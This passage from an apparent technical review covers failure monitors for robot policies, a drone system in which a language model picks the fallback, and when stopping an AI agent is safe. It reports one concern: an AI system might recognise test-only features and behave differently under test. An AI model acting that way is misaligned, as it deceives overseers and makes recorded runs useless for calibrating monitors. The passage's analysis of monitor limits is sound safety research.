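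- The property may depend on a physical state that no sensor measures, such as how much grip the tyres have left.
- It may concern future behaviour, such as whether another driver will eventually give way.
- The check may take longer than the system can wait.

The symbolic state can also be wrong. If the foundation model leaves a pedestrian out of the list, the check for pedestrians passes and the robot drives on. The agenda acknowledges that later reasoning can then be formally correct but based on a false description of the world. A camera network that checks itself has the same problem, and a list of objects does not solve it. However, engineers can compare the list with data from an independent sensor, which makes the error easier to investigate. The agenda recommends testing wherever nobody can prove that the symbols match the physical world, but reports no experiments of its own.

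### Failure monitors for robot policies

A robot policy is a network that chooses a robot's actions from its sensor readings. Researchers have built several monitors for large policies and set their alarm thresholds by conformal calibration or a close variant. None of these monitors checks whether an input lies in a verified region.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation from March, describes a monitor called Sentinel, which first appeared in a 2024 paper. The policies it monitors plan several actions at a time, carry out the first few, then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. At each step, Sentinel samples many possible plans and measures how much their distribution over the overlapping period differs from the previous step's. It adds up these changes and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. A robot that keeps switching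 between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right would trigger it.

A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-and-language model to check, from a video of the task so far, whether the robot is making progress. In simulations where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check alone caught 44% of all failures, and the two checks together caught 93%.

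In another simulation, unfamiliarity was a poor indicator of failure. Two robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and they succeeded 41% of the time. Detectors that compared the robots' observations with earlier successful runs raised a false alarm in every run that succeeded. The best version of the consistency check caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 7% of the successes.

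Sentinel also caught all ten failures of a real robot pushing a chair, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. Catching ten out of ten failures is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. The consistency check's threshold came from only ten successful runs, too few to support a 5% limit on false alarms. Agia varied the sizes and positions of objects but did not test new tasks.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (May 2026) does test new tasks. Its monitor computes scores during a run from the internal values of a vision-language-action model, a foundation model that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. People label each training run only as a success or a failure, without marking when a failed run went wrong. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also pushes the scores within a failed run to be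 higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the scores of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance.

| Policy and setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New tasks, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 85% | 83% | 51% |
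| π₀, simulation | 89% | 89% | 63% |
| π₀.₅, simulation | 86% | 71% | 61% |
| π₀.₅, real robot with cubes | 97% | 91% | 68% |
| π₀.₅, real robot in a kitchen | 97% | 97% | 63% |

These are good results for tasks the monitor never saw in training, but the tests allowed many false alarms. The simulation results are averaged over settings that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. The conformal limit on false alarms applies to a new task only if its successful runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which cannot be assumed in general.

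*Robot-WATCHDOG* (October 2026) monitors explicit objects, much as recommended in the research agenda. It tracks each object and the robot's hand, and compares their paths and relations with those in expert demonstrations. It can therefore detect a misplaced cup even when the robot's movements look normal. Its simpler scoring method, which needs no training, detected failures much better than the alternatives based on whole images.

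However, the monitor's alarm rates did not match the chosen levels. At a setting of 5%, it flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps, and at 99% it flagged only 10–15%. It also tracks only the centre of each object, so it cannot detect whether a cup is upside down, and it can fail if the tracking software confuses two objects. The main tests cover six tasks, each with its own demonstrations, and do not include any new tasks.

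More capable models could undermine this kind of calibration in another way. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system might recognise features found only in tests and behave differently when it sees them. Recorded runs would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, however many of them engineers collected.

### A language model that chooses the fallback

AESOP keeps fallbacks within reach while a slow large language model chooses among them. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed it for hazards that engineers did not foresee, such as burning debris on a drone's landing pad. Its fast detector uses a small language model to convert a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which it compares 20 times a second with lists from earlier normal flights. If none is similar, the large model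 chooses either to continue the flight or to divert to a particular recovery region, such as an empty field. While the large model runs, the drone makes movements shared by the routes to all the available regions, usually slowing down, so it does not have to commit to one yet.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen region within a fixed time if a safe plan exists at the start, the drone moves as its motion model predicts, and the large model answers before a deadline. In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the chosen region. A planner that looked for a route only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%, and one that kept a fallback plan but ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23%.

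The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. In timing tests for the real drone, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds when it reasoned step by step. At the simulated drone's speed of 2.5 m/s, the drone would fly 47 metres in that time, although it would need less room if it slowed down or hovered. Newer or smaller models may answer faster, but engineers still have to choose a deadline the model will meet.

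The proof covers the journey to the region but not the decision to go there. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones, so it would have let the flight continue in 11% of the dangerous cases. The proof also gives no protection if the fast detector misses the hazard, because the large model then never assesses it.

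### When is stopping safe?

Stopping is a safe fallback if the system is safe when it stops and stays safe without further action. In Simplex architecture terms, the fallback command is "do nothing", and the recoverable set contains the states from which doing nothing is enough. This set includes a drone on the ground but not one in the air, so AESOP has to take a flying drone to a recovery region first. A robot arm holding a plate may be safe to stop, but not if the plate is over a lit stove.

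The same test applies to an AI agent that operates software. Suppose an agent moves £100 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If a monitor stops the agent between these steps, the money is missing from both. Databases solve this with transactions, which apply all the changes in a group or none of them. A monitor can safely stop an agent inside a transaction at any point before the commit. A program translator is even easier to stop, because the old program keeps running until someone accepts the new one.

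Many software agents can hold a command until the monitor's check has finished, whereas a car keeps moving while its monitor computes. The vision-and-language monitor that *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used for comparison took 2.3 seconds per step. An agent that made five changes a second without waiting would make about 12 before the alarm.

Stopping the agent works less well once an action has effects outside its control. Stopping cannot recall an email or recover a deleted file that has no backup, so the check has to come before the action. Stopping an agent that provides a continuous service can also be dangerous. If the agent controls the cooling in a data centre, its last setting may be wrong an hour later, so a simpler controller has to take over.

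Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers could build AI hardware with a provably reliable remote off switch. Such a proof would establish that the system stops when someone presses the switch, but whether stopping is safe would still depend on what the system was doing at the time.
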